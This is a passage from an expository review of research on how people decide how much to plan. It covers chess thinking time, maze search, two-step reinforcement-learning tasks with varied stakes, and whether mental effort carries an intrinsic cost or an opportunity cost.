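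People were also much less sensitive than they should have been to the gap between the best route and the next best. A large gap, which means that further clicks are unlikely to change the choice, did make people more likely to stop.

### Thinking time in chess

The maze displays everything a person has revealed, so people don't have to hold their plans in memory. Chess players have to plan in their heads, and researchers can usually observe only how long they think. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 12.49 million games on Lichess, leaving out the opening moves because players often memorize them.

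To estimate how much a player could gain from thinking in each position, the researchers used Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human. They compared the move it prefers after looking one move ahead with the move it prefers after a search to a depth of 15:

benefit of computation = chance of winning after the deep search's move − chance of winning after the shallow search's move

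Both chances come from the deep search and do not account for the clock. In one position, the shallow search selects capturing a pawn with the queen. The deep search finds that this capture allows the opponent a winning attack and that a different queen move prevents it, so the benefit is high. If both searches select the same move, the benefit is zero.

Players thought longer when the benefit was higher in all 11 time limits studied. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was 0.67 seconds. Within a player's game, the correlation between thinking time and benefit was only about 0.1 to 0.2. The relation was slightly stronger among better players, but this might have been because Stockfish's shallow search was closer to the initial judgments of strong players than to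 those of weak ones. The researchers tested this by replacing the shallow search with a program trained to imitate weaker players, and the result held.

A player can't know the benefit of thinking before doing it. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves could turn out to be best. They treated each move's value as uncertain, centered on the shallow estimate, with a spread equal to the difference between the shallow and deep estimates. This measure predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer when the expected benefit was higher, even in positions where deep search would not have changed the move. This fits the theory, in which planning depends on what the agent is unsure about. But the spread comes from a deep search that the player has not done, so the measure still partly depends on knowing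 the answer in advance.

The researchers used the games to estimate how much using up time on the clock lowers a player's chance of winning. They grouped moves by the time left and the strength of the player's position, and calculated how often players in each group went on to win. Suppose players in level positions win 50% of the time with 100 seconds left and 46% with 80 seconds left. Thinking for 20 seconds then lowers the chance of winning by 4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to a move that raises the chance by at least as much.

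The measured cost rose faster than the time spent and was higher when less time remained. A player who weighed this cost against the benefit would think longer in slower games and add less and less time for each further increase in benefit. The players' average thinking times showed both patterns.

People's thinking times fit the theory less well within a game. Other things being equal, players should move faster as the clock runs down, but they were slowest midway through their time and faster at the start and end. They also thought longer in games with longer time limits, even when the time left, the position and the benefit of thinking were the same. Russek and colleagues suggest that players had planned some early moves before the game, and that they may use a typical thinking time for each kind of game instead of adjusting fully to the clock.

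### Using extra time where it helps

Another way to test the theory is to hold the position constant and vary the time available. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, found two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times on Lichess. Deep search improved the chance of winning by about 0.15 in one position and not at all in the other.

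Players thought longer in games with longer time limits, and the increase was much steeper in the position where computation was valuable. Their moves also improved with more time, but only in that position, and the improvement soon leveled off. The results were similar for the time left on the clock, which is a useful check because players choose their own time limits, and those who prefer slow games might differ from those who prefer fast ones.

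In the valuable position, weaker players made more use of extra time than stronger players. This seems to conflict with the finding that better players' thinking follows the benefit of more thought more closely. But Stockfish assigns a position the same benefit whoever is playing, while the real benefit depends on what the player sees at first glance. A strong player who spots the right move immediately has little to gain from thinking longer.

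With only two positions, though, it is hard to know which difference between them mattered. One may have had more plausible moves or looked more dangerous. Kuperwajs and colleagues plan to study a wider range.

### Planning how much to plan

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, asked whether people decide how detailed a plan to make. Someone packing for a flight might plan to take a car to the airport but leave the walk from security to the gate until later. In their model, an agent can plan each future step precisely, roughly or not at all, and precision has a cost:

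cost of planning a step = sum over actions of *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the probability of taking an action under the plan, and *q* is its probability without one. If an agent without a plan would move in each of four directions with a probability of 25%, planning to go left for certain takes 2 bits. Narrowing the choice to left or up, with equal probability, takes 1 bit, and leaving the step unplanned takes 0 bits. The agent chooses how precisely to plan each step to maximize its expected reward minus the weighted number of bits it uses for planning, including the planning it will do later.

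In the first experiment, 50 people found their way through 50 mazes. They took longer to make their first move in mazes where the model's best initial plan had a higher planning cost. Planning cost explained 12% of the differences between mazes in average response time (on a logarithmic scale), while the number of locations examined by A*, a standard search program, explained almost none. Planning cost was also the strongest predictor when the researchers combined it with seven other measures, such as the length of the route and the number of turns.

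The second experiment, with 60 people, tested what they had already planned. Partway through some mazes, the player's marker disappeared and reappeared somewhere else. If people had planned for the new location, they should have moved on quickly. Their response times rose with the difference between the model's plans for the old and new locations. But when the researchers added the straight-line distance between the two locations to the analysis, the effect of that difference became much weaker, though still significant, and distance was the stronger predictor. People may take longer to find a marker that has moved further across the screen.

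The first experiment is therefore the better evidence that people leave parts of a plan for later. It supports the value of computation less directly, because neither experiment varied how much people could gain from planning or how much effort planning took.

### Simpler explanations for the same behavior

Chess players' thinking time also varies with features of a position that they could notice without estimating the benefit of thinking longer. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, studied more than 80,000 moves by professional players. The players thought longer when there were more moves to consider and when the best two moves were close in value, and they thought for less time when their clocks were low. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that in fast games between strong online players,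 thinking time peaked when the best move was about a tenth of a pawn better than the second best, and fell when one move was clearly better.

A player who slowed down whenever two moves looked about equally good could therefore appear to be following the value of computation. But thinking gains nothing in some close choices, such as when both moves are certain to win. Russek and colleagues accounted for playing strength and time limits in their main analyses, but not for the closeness of the best moves or the number of options, so these cues might explain part of the relation they found. They also acknowledge that people in many tasks respond more slowly as the number or difficulty of the options grows, with each increase adding less time than the last. This could produce the same curve as a rising value of time, although it would not explain why players think longer in slower games.

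Another possibility is that players don't estimate the value of thinking beforehand, but think until one move seems clearly best. They would then take longer whenever their first idea turned out to be bad, which is also when deeper search is most useful. Data from professional players fit this explanation well. Sunde and colleagues found that faster moves were better on average, even after accounting for time pressure and measured difficulty. Players may have thought longest about positions they found hard for reasons the difficulty measures missed, so this result doesn't show that thinking made their moves worse.

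Russek and colleagues reply that players might distribute their time well by following a simple rule, without calculating benefits or costs. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) similarly interprets its results as consistent with chess experts quickly sensing which positions need longer thought. This defense is reasonable, but it weakens the claim. Researchers then can't tell from the chess results whether a player estimates the value of thinking or has learned from experience when to think. To find out, they would need positions in which the usual cues are misleading.

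The maze results are harder to explain with one simple cue. The rule "look first where the largest rewards can be" accounts for much of the change in search order, especially as people had learned from instructions and practice where those rewards were, but it doesn't explain when people stopped searching. In the first set of experiments, people became more willing to accept a route of a given value as they made more clicks. The optimal strategy does this too, because less is left to discover, but a rule with a fixed standard for a good enough route does not.

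### When researchers choose the cost to fit

The theory is hard to refute when researchers infer how much people mind thinking from how much they think, as the 2022 maze experiments did for each person. Someone who never clicked would be optimal if they minded waiting three seconds more than losing 3.75 points, as would someone who clicked on everything if they didn't mind waiting at all. The number of clicks a person made therefore couldn't be evidence against the theory.

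Other results could still have refuted the model. It had to explain both where a person clicked and when they stopped with a single cost, and the estimate of that cost had to work on mazes that the researchers had not used to fit it. The model also predicted that people who clicked less would keep more closely to the most promising route, a pattern called best-first search, because a high cost favors clicks that are likely to settle the choice quickly. As predicted, the number of clicks correlated negatively with best-first search, at −0.48, or −0.35 after allowing for the pattern that random clicking would produce.

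The forward-search preference is another way to protect the theory. In the road-trip experiment, breadth-first search predicted people best until the researchers added a fitted preference for forward search to every model. The optimal strategy then predicted them best, and the comparison was fair because every model had the same addition. The researchers suggest that people find it harder to imagine future steps out of order. This is plausible, but they proposed the difficulty to explain a departure they had already observed. The explanation would be more convincing if someone measured the difficulty independently and used it to predict new results.

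Other studies did not fit the cost of thinking to the behavior they were explaining. Ho and colleagues used the same weight for planning costs in their experiments as in an earlier simulation. Russek and colleagues measured the cost of clock time from wins and losses, so the data could contradict the theory's prediction about how players respond as their time runs down. In a study by He and colleagues, a click had one of two prices, and when rewards were small, people clicked much less at the higher price.

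Even when an experiment sets a fixed charge per click, the total cost of a click is uncertain. When Callaway and colleagues charged 1 point per click, people often stopped too early. If the researchers had estimated the cost from behavior, they would probably have found that it was more than 1 point, and some of the early stopping would have looked rational. It may have been rational, since clicking and keeping track of totals take effort. The researchers had tried to remove one hidden cost, the value of people's time, by making everyone spend at least seven seconds on each maze.

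The evidence that people plan where it can help most does not depend on a fitted cost. In a second experiment, which deducted 1 point per click, Callaway and colleagues told 53 people whether the largest rewards were at the beginnings or the ends of routes. People made 95% of their first clicks at the ends when the largest rewards were there, and 0.3% when the largest rewards were at the beginnings. The evidence that people plan the right amount is weaker, because even in these mazes they scored only about 80% as much as the optimal strategy.

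## Whether people plan more when more is at stake

If people weigh the gain from planning against the time and effort it takes, raising the rewards should make some of them plan more. Testing this requires a task where planning earns more than cached behavior, and Kool and colleagues found in 2016 that planning earns hardly any more in the original two-step task.

### A task in which planning pays

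In the original task, every trial begins with the same two spaceships. One flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the purple planet otherwise, and the other does the reverse. The player then chooses between two aliens on the planet, each of which gives a piece of treasure with a probability that drifts between 25% and 75%. Suppose the ship that usually goes to red happens to go to purple, and an alien there gives treasure. A cached agent becomes more likely to take the same ship again, while a planner becomes more likely to take the other, because that ship usually goes to purple.

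The task therefore distinguishes the two strategies, but they yield almost the same reward. Suppose the better alien on red gives treasure 60% of the time and the better one on purple 50%. The ship that usually flies to red then leads to treasure 57% of the time and the other ship 53%, so choosing the better ship raises the chance of treasure by only four percentage points.

Kool and colleagues identified five features of the original task that keep planning from earning more reward. The aliens' probabilities are too similar, and they drift so slowly that cached values can track them. Rare flights sometimes take a well-chosen ship to the wrong planet. The choice of planet matters less because each planet has two aliens, and at least one of them is likely to be fairly good. A single result, treasure or nothing, also gives little information about how good an alien is. In simulations, fixing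 any one of these features made little difference. The revised task, described in the first section, fixes all five, which made the relation between planning and reward about 230 times stronger, though it was close to zero to begin with.

The researchers then analyzed data from 381 people who had played one task or the other. The correlation between a person's model-based weight and their earnings was 0.55 in the revised task and 0.10 in the original, which was no different from chance. A line fitted to the revised task's results predicts 0.58 points per trial for someone who uses only cached values and 1.25 for someone who only plans, a gain of 0.67. In the original task, the predicted gain is 0.002.

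Suppose that a person finds planning worth the effort only if it gains them more than 2 points per trial, so they don't plan in either task. If all the rewards become five times larger, the gain from planning rises to 3.35 points in the revised task but only to 0.01 in the original. The value of computation therefore predicts that higher stakes will increase planning in the revised task but not in the original. Someone who simply tried harder whenever the rewards were large would plan more in both.

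Even with the stakes unchanged, people planned more in the revised task, with a median weight of 0.48 compared with 0.27 in the original. But the revised task also includes losses and perfectly reliable flights, and Kool and colleagues acknowledge that such features might prompt people to plan whether or not planning increases their reward. Varying the stakes within each task avoids this problem.

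### Multiplying the rewards by five

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) varied the stakes in both tasks in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*. A cue at the start of each trial showed players whether the treasure would count once or five times, and the two kinds of trial came in random order. The analysis covered 98 people in the revised task and 100 in the original.

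| Task | Median weight, low stakes | Median weight, high stakes | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Original | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

These figures come from a version of the model in which every parameter could differ between low and high stakes. The increase in the revised task was significant but not large. If the changes in people's weights followed a bell curve, an average change of 0.32 standard deviations would mean about 63% of people had a higher weight when the stakes were high.

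In the original task the median also rose, but the weights varied so much from person to person that the average change was close to zero. The difference between the two tasks was itself significant (*p* = 0.014). This is the relevant comparison, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups really differing.

A second analysis looked at how the last trial's result affected the next choice. In the revised task, a better-than-expected result made people more likely to return to the same planet, whichever pair of ships they now had, especially when the stakes were high. Reliance on cached values did not measurably fall, although it should if planning replaces it. But in simulated players who did shift weight from cached values to planning, the same analysis detected the increase in planning 99% of the time and the decrease in cached control only 9%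 of the time.

In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman argue that reliability theories cannot explain the result. They say the same of Keramati's model, because planning in it depends on how uncertain the cached values are, but that seems too strong. The value of perfect information is in the same units as the rewards, so if an agent multiplies its cached values by five when it sees the cue, the value of perfect information also becomes five times larger. The average reward per second determines the cost of planning in Keramati's model, and it is the same for both kinds of trial because they are mixed together. Keramati's rule would then also predict more planning when the stakes are high.

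### Making planning harder

Cost-benefit theories also predict that people will plan less if planning becomes harder and the rewards stay the same. Kool, Gershman and Cushman tested this in four experiments with about 100 people each, reported in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*. On easy trials, players chose one of three ships, each flying to a different planet. On hard trials, they first chose between two space stations, each leading to a different pair of ships, so a planner had to look one step further ahead.

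| Experiment | Time per choice | Did planning earn more? | Weight on easy trials | Weight for the first choice on hard trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | Yes | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 seconds | Yes | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2 seconds | No | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 10 seconds | No | 0.61 | 0.50 |

People planned less on hard trials in every experiment. They might have been unable to plan that far rather than unwilling, so the second experiment gave them more training and more time. It also included occasional test trials on which a diamond worth 200 points appeared on one planet, compared with the usual maximum of 9. People made the right first choice on 88% of the hard test trials. The 54 people who made no mistakes on any test trial, easy or hard, still planned less on ordinary hard trials.

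This is fairly good evidence of unwillingness, but it does not rule out a difference in ability. Each person had only six hard test trials, and someone who makes mistakes on 10% of such trials would still get all six right 53% of the time. The diamond also showed players where to go, whereas on ordinary trials they had to remember which of three changing planets was best while working out how to get there.

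In the first experiment, planning made less difference to earnings at the first step of a hard trial than on an easy trial, so people might have planned less on hard trials because planning added less to their earnings. In the third and fourth experiments, Kool and colleagues therefore changed the payoffs so that planning brought no advantage on either kind of trial, and people still planned less on the hard ones.

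Planning gained nothing in these two experiments, so an agent that knew this would not have made even a small effort to plan. People did plan less, with a weight of 0.61 on easy trials in the fourth experiment compared with 0.82 in the second, but they still planned a good deal. In 2016, Kool and colleagues suggested two reasons why people plan in the original task. People may believe that planning helps because it usually does in everyday life, or long training on where the ships go may make them assume that they should use what they learned.

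The first reason is hard to reconcile with the stakes experiment. If people believed that planning would earn them more reward, they should have planned more in the original task when the rewards were five times larger, but they did not. The second reason is consistent with that result, but it means some of the planning in these experiments comes from following what seem to be the instructions, not from weighing the benefits of planning against the effort.

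### Later tests of the stakes effect

Other studies have repeatedly found the stakes effect in adults. Bolenz, Profitt and colleagues (2022), in *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, tested 126 students on the revised task with the same fivefold multiplier. In some blocks the ships kept their destinations, and in others one pair swapped destinations every 6 to 14 trials, so planners had to keep updating their model of the flights. The model-based weight was higher at high stakes in both kinds of block. The Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none, was 6.9 million for the stable blocks and 19.3 for the changing ones.

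An earlier report had already included some of these students, but a second study, with 205 new participants and stable flights, found the effect as clearly as the first. People also collected more treasure when it counted for more. In the first study's stable blocks, for example, they exceeded the average available by 0.62 pieces per trial at high stakes and by 0.32 at low stakes.

Bolenz and colleagues wanted to know why some people respond to stakes more than others. They expected a smaller response from people high in need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys demanding thought, because these people might plan whatever the reward. The correlations between the trait and the stakes effect were 0.00 and 0.12 in the first study and 0.06 in the second, and Bayes factors of about 4 to 9 favored no correlation.

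This is only weak evidence against cost-benefit theories, which don't predict a simple correlation between need for cognition and the stakes effect. Suppose planning gains a person 1 point at low stakes and 5 at high stakes. Someone who minds the effort of planning as much as losing 0.5 points plans at both, someone who minds it as much as losing 3 points plans only at high stakes, and someone who minds it as much as losing 6 points never plans. Only the second person plans more when the stakes rise, so the correlation could be close to zero even if need for cognition reflects how much people mind the effort of thinking. A correlation may also be hard to detect because the stakes effect is a difference between two estimated weights, each of which is rough for a single person, and because the students' scores for need for cognition were mostly above the middle of the scale.

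In the largest replication, *Incentives Boost Model-Based Control Across a Range of Severity*, Patzelt, Kool and colleagues tested 839 people online and gave them questionnaires on psychiatric symptoms and traits. The model-based weight was again higher at high stakes. People with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms planned less at both low and high stakes, but higher stakes increased their planning about as much as anyone else's. People who scored high on sensation seeking planned less only at low stakes, so higher stakes increased their planning more.

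Kool and colleagues infer from results like these that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may plan less because they find planning more effortful, not because they care less about rewards. But a lower ability to plan could produce the same pattern, and most people in the online sample were not patients.

The evidence on alcohol is mixed. In the online sample, scores on an alcohol-use questionnaire were unrelated to planning. But a 2025 paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, listed by Kool's CDM Lab, reports impaired arbitration between the two strategies in alcohol users. Comparing users with non-users can reveal differences that a questionnaire score in a general sample misses, but those differences can also be due to something other than alcohol use.

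Smid, Ganesan and colleagues (2023), in *Neurocognitive basis of model-based decision making and its metacontrol in childhood*, describe an earlier study by their group in which children aged 5 to 11 clearly planned, and planned more as they got older, but did not consistently plan more when the stakes were high. The ability to plan therefore seems to develop before the tendency to plan more when the stakes are high. Smid and colleagues add that the effect of stakes on planning gets stronger from adolescence to adulthood and weaker again in old age.

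In their 2023 study, they looked for what distinguishes the children who do respond to stakes. They gave 69 children aged 6 to 12 the revised task, with treasure that turned from blue to gold when it was worth five times as much. Of these children, 96% could say which ship went to which planet. The size of a child's stakes effect was related to their score on a test of inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic response. In the 44 children with usable brain scans, it was also related to the thickness of several areas of the cortex, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The researchers used many cognitive tests and their whole-brain search was exploratory, so these relations need confirming in other children.

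Larger rewards do not improve every kind of control. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* tested people's tendency to act when they might win something and hold back when they might lose something, even when the opposite response is correct. Correct responses could win or save either 10 or 50 points. If people exert more control when it is worth more, they should have overcome the bias more often with 50 points at stake. They responded more slowly but overcame it no more often. The task did not involve planning, so this result does not contradict the stakes effect. But it shows that people can slow down for a large reward without choosing better, which makes slower responses weak evidence that someone is planning.

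### Attention, choice noise and trying harder

A large reward might change behavior in ways that only look like more planning. For example, people may choose more consistently when more is at stake. In the 2017 experiment, the inverse temperature, which measures this consistency, rose in both tasks when the stakes were high.

More consistent choices can look like more planning. In the first section's example, a player with a weight of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 1 has just received 4 points from ship A, and chooses the equivalent ship C 73% of the time. Raising the weight to 1 increases that probability to 88%, and so does doubling the inverse temperature while the weight stays at 0.5. The two changes have different effects when the same pair of ships returns. The player then chooses A again 88% of the time with either weight, but 98% of the time with the higher inverse temperature.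 Kool and colleagues let both parameters vary with the stakes, so fitting the model to both kinds of trial could separate the two effects, and the weight still rose with the stakes in the revised task.

Arousal and attention are also unlikely to explain the whole effect. People chose more consistently at high stakes in the original task too, so they must have noticed the cue and cared about it. If general alertness were enough to increase planning, it should have done so in both tasks. Because the trials came in random order, people relied on earlier results from both high- and low-stakes trials, whatever the current stakes. They therefore had not paid more attention to the results they relied on at high stakes, though they may have tried harder to remember them.

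The original task also provides the main evidence against a simple rule to try harder when rewards are large, but that evidence is a single comparison between two groups of about 100 people. Studies by Bolenz, Patzelt and Smid and their respective colleagues used only the revised task, in which planning increases reward, so they replicated the increase in planning but not the lack of an increase when planning is useless. The two tasks also differ in how hard they are and in how well they measure planning. In the original task, the middle half of the low-stakes weights ranged from 0 to 0.83, and such a wide spread would make an effect harder to detect.

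It is also unclear how players of the original task could have known that planning was useless. They might have learned it from their results, as Kool and colleagues suggest, but the results are very noisy. If the chance of treasure is about one half, a player who tried each strategy for 100 trials would, by luck alone, get at least seven more pieces from one than the other about a third of the time. But players may not have needed to know that planning was useless. If people increase their effort only after noticing that it helps, they would not do so in a task where it never noticeably helped.

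The stakes effect therefore fits both a fresh calculation of the value of planning and a rule learned from experience. An agent that calculates the gain can respond to the first cue it sees, because it knows what multiplying by five means, whereas an agent that learns from results should respond more as it finds out how much planning earns. Comparing the stakes effect in early and late trials would help to separate the two accounts, provided that people had not already learned about the task during practice.

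### How two-step choices can mislead

All of these results depend on inferring people's strategies from their choices. Researchers often do this by checking whether a player repeats a choice after a reward. In 2018, Feher da Silva and Hare examined how changing the task's structure alters what planners and cached agents would do after a reward. A pattern that identifies a strategy in one version of the task may therefore not identify it in another. Kool and colleagues cite this work to explain why they did not use such patterns in their own experiments. They add that when rewards are points, it is unclear which results count as good. A player who expected 7 points would be disappointed by 4, so the researcher needs a model of what the player expected.

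Fitting a full model avoids these mistakes only if the model resembles what people do. In the 2016 study, the fitted weights implied substantial planning in the revised task. Yet after a reward, when the other pair of ships appeared, people returned to the rewarding planet less often than even a purely cached agent did in simulations. Kool and colleagues suggested that this happens because people forget what they have learned about ships they have not seen for a while. The model does not include such forgetting.

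This flaw matters less for the stakes effect than for the weights. If forgetting distorts a person's weight by the same amount at low and high stakes, the difference between the two weights is still informative. But if people try harder to remember when the treasure is worth five times as much, better recall could raise the estimated weight. Fitting a model that lets the amount of forgetting vary with the stakes would show how much of the effect remains.

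## Whether the cost of mental effort is intrinsic or an opportunity cost

The stakes effect fits a cost-benefit calculation if larger rewards increase the gain from planning without changing its cost. But the cost may change too. If effort is unpleasant or physically taxing regardless of what else the person could be doing, its cost is intrinsic and need not depend on the rewards. If the cost is what the person gives up by spending time or mental capacity on planning, it is an opportunity cost. When they give up other rewards in the same task, larger rewards increase both the gain from planning and its cost.

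### What people pay to avoid thinking

When two mental tasks pay the same, people tend to choose the easier one, a pattern psychologists call demand avoidance. People also want extra money to take on the harder task. This is called effort discounting because effort lowers the value of a reward, much as delay does.

*Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* recommends measuring people's aversion to mental work by the reward they forgo to avoid it. If someone is indifferent between 50 euros for half an hour of a hard task and 42 euros for half an hour of an easy one, avoiding the extra effort is worth 8 euros to them.

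The tasks last equally long, so the 8 euros can't be compensation for lost time. Effort discounting is therefore good evidence for some cost besides time, but it doesn't show that the cost is intrinsic. The person can also think about what to cook for dinner during the easy task, but not during the hard one. They may want the 8 euros because hard thinking is unpleasant, or because it keeps them from thinking about other things.

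### A cost in the chemistry of the brain

In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) propose that mental effort is costly because of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter. Cognitive control relies on the lateral prefrontal cortex, where neurons release glutamate. If too much collects outside the cells, it can disrupt signaling and even damage neurons. According to Wiehler and colleagues, the brain limits this build-up by making the region more costly to use. Some psychologists used to argue instead that self-control draws on a general supply of energy, such as blood glucose. Wiehler and colleagues reply that the evidence for this theory is weak, and that it doesn't explain why a day of looking at things is less tiring than a day of hard thinking.

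In a test of this idea, 40 people spent 6.25 hours on two letter tasks. In one task, they sorted each letter as a vowel or consonant, or as a capital or lowercase letter, depending on its color. In the other, they judged whether each letter matched an earlier one. For 24 people, the sorting rule changed 12 times in every 24 letters, and they had to remember the letter three places back. For the other 16, the rule changed once, and they had to remember only the previous letter.

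After each set of 24 letters, people chose between a small reward with little or no waiting, effort or risk and 50 euros with a longer wait, a harder half-hour of mental work, a harder half-hour of cycling, or a lower chance of being paid. Over the day, the group with the hard tasks chose the small reward more often when the 50 euros required waiting or effort, but not when it was risky. The group with the easy tasks showed no such shift. Both groups had worked for the same time, and their ratings of their own fatigue rose equally.

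The evidence about glutamate is less clear. Magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which measures chemicals in living tissue, showed that the hard-task group ended the day with more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex than the easy-task group, but not in the visual cortex. The prefrontal difference arose mainly because glutamate fell in the easy-task group, whereas Wiehler and colleagues had expected it to rise in the hard-task group. They suggest that glutamate started high in both groups because the scanner was unfamiliar, and that hard work kept it from falling.

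A second measurement fits their prediction better. Glutamate and the related chemical glutamine diffused faster in the prefrontal cortex of the hard-task group as the day went on, which could mean that more of both was outside the cells. People with a larger increase in diffusion shifted more toward low-cost options, with a correlation of 0.43. Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that glutamate limits cognitive control. The proposed cost also builds up over hours, so it doesn't explain why someone who has just started working would avoid a half-second of planning.

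### Time and mental capacity have other uses

In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) start from the fact that the mental processes people use for demanding tasks can serve only a few tasks at once. Using them for one task keeps them from others, so the cost is the value of their next-best use. On this view, people experience that cost as effort. The same tax form should therefore feel harder to fill in when a good film is on in the room.

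The feeling of effort can't show whether the cost of mental effort is intrinsic or an opportunity cost. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) notes that a signal of cost could reflect the use of metabolic resources as well as missed opportunities.

Time is also limited, and its opportunity cost is easier to calculate than that of mental capacity. Keramati's model calculates it by multiplying the seconds spent planning by the average reward per second. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes the same calculation in models of how quickly animals act. The opportunity cost of time has a clear advantage over an intrinsic cost, because researchers can calculate it from a task's rewards and timing without inferring it from the choices the theory is supposed to explain.

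However, the average depends on which alternatives the person counts. *Performance-gated deliberation* points out that people face choices at several levels, such as whether to leave a job and whether to leave a career, and that each level has its own alternatives. For a player in a laboratory, an extra second of thought might delay the next trial or delay going home.

### Expected value of control

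The expected value of control theory, which Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen published in 2013, can accept either kind of cost. It applies the logic of the value of computation to cognitive control. For each amount of control a person could exert,

expected value of control = expected payoff with that much control − cost of that much control

The person should choose the amount of effort with the highest value. *Cognitive Reserve?* adds that this amount depends on control efficacy, which is how much effort improves performance. If more effort wouldn't improve performance, a larger reward gives the person no reason to try harder.

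Suppose an agent can exert no control, moderate control or strong control, with expected payoffs of 5, 8 and 9 points and costs of 0, 1.5 and 3. The net values are 5, 6.5 and 6, so moderate control is best. If the payoffs double and the costs stay the same, the net values become 10, 14.5 and 15, and strong control is best. If the costs double too, moderate control remains best.

Shenhav and colleagues treated control as intrinsically costly, but the formula works with any cost. Evidence that people exert more control when doing so brings a larger reward therefore supports the theory without showing where the cost comes from.

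### When all the rewards rise together

The two views lead to different predictions when every reward in a task rises. The calculation below is derived from the definitions and is not an experimental result. It uses the second section's example, in which planning gains 1 point on average and costs 1.5. On the intrinsic view, the cost is fixed at 1.5. On the opportunity-cost view, the cost is 1.5 because planning takes half a second and the person earns an average of 3 points a second.

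If all the rewards are five times larger, planning gains 5 points. With a fixed intrinsic cost of 1.5 points, planning is now worthwhile. With an opportunity cost, it still isn't, because the person now earns 15 points a second and gives up 7.5 points by planning for half a second. Multiplying the rewards by any other positive number wouldn't change this second result, because it multiplies the gain and the opportunity cost equally.

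In most experiments on the stakes effect, high- and low-stakes trials come in random order. If half the trials are high-stakes and all trials take about the same time, the average reward rate is 9 points a second and the opportunity cost of planning is 4.5 points. This is less than the 5 points planning gains on a high-stakes trial and more than the 1 point it gains on a low-stakes trial. The intrinsic-cost and opportunity-cost views then both predict planning only on high-stakes trials.

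| Kind of trial | Gain from planning | Fixed cost | Opportunity cost | Who should plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, all trials low | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Neither |
| High stakes, all trials high | 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | Only an agent with a fixed cost |
| Low stakes, half of trials high | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Neither |
| High stakes, half of trials high | 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Both |
| High stakes, three-quarters of trials high | 5 | 1.5 | 6 | Only an agent with a fixed cost |

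Mixed-stakes experiments like those of Kool and Bolenz therefore don't distinguish the views. An experimenter could distinguish them by presenting high and low stakes in separate blocks, or by changing the proportion of high-stakes trials. Changing the proportion has the advantage of letting the experimenter compare identical trials. If people plan less on a high-stakes trial when most of the other trials are also high-stakes, a fixed cost can't explain the difference.

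Either experiment would have to last a fixed time, with people completing as many trials as they can. If the number of trials is fixed, as in the blocks of 80 that Bolenz and colleagues used, a player who thinks for longer loses no treasure and only finishes later. The player then gives up only time they could have spent on something else afterward, and the value of that time doesn't depend on the stakes.

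The prediction also doesn't apply to every opportunity cost. If planning a route to the right planet keeps someone from planning their weekend, the value of planning the weekend stays the same when the treasure is worth more, so this opportunity cost would behave like a fixed cost. More planning in a block of high-stakes trials would therefore be evidence against the average reward rate as the cost of thinking, but not against the broader view of Kurzban and colleagues.

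### Working in a rich environment

Several experiments have varied the average reward rate, but in tasks that test perception and cognitive control rather than planning. In *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, Otto and Daw (2019) gave people 15 or 20 minutes to complete as many short trials as they could. Before each trial, people saw how much a correct response would earn, from 1 to 100 cents. The amount drifted up and down, so people went through richer and poorer periods.

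Otto and Daw estimated the average each person had experienced by updating it after every trial:

new average = *m* × old average + (1 − *m*) × reward per second since the last update

Here *m* is (1 − α)^*τ*, where *τ* is the number of seconds since the last update and α is a learning rate. The α that best fitted people's response times was 0.0031, so old rewards lose half their influence in just under four minutes.

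In the first experiment, 32 people judged which of two squares contained more dots. In the second, 50 people did the Simon task, in which they pressed a left or right key according to a circle's color and had to ignore which side of the screen it was on. In the third, 33 people switched between judging a square's color and judging its pattern. In all three, people responded faster and made more mistakes when their average reward had been high.

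The opportunity-cost view predicts this, and a fixed cost of effort doesn't. But people seem to have reduced their effort as well as their time. In the Simon task, they made more mistakes even when they responded at the same speed, which saving time alone wouldn't explain. In the third experiment, slower responses were no more accurate than fast ones, so people could have saved time without making more mistakes, but they made more anyway. Otto and Daw suggest that a high average reward may make people withdraw effort by reflex, whether or not this is worthwhile in the task at hand.

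The reward on offer had no effect on speed or accuracy in any of the experiments, although both views predict more effort when a correct response earns more. Otto and Daw suggest that the displayed number may have had less effect than rewards people had received, or that the effect of the average reward may have hidden the effect of the reward on offer.

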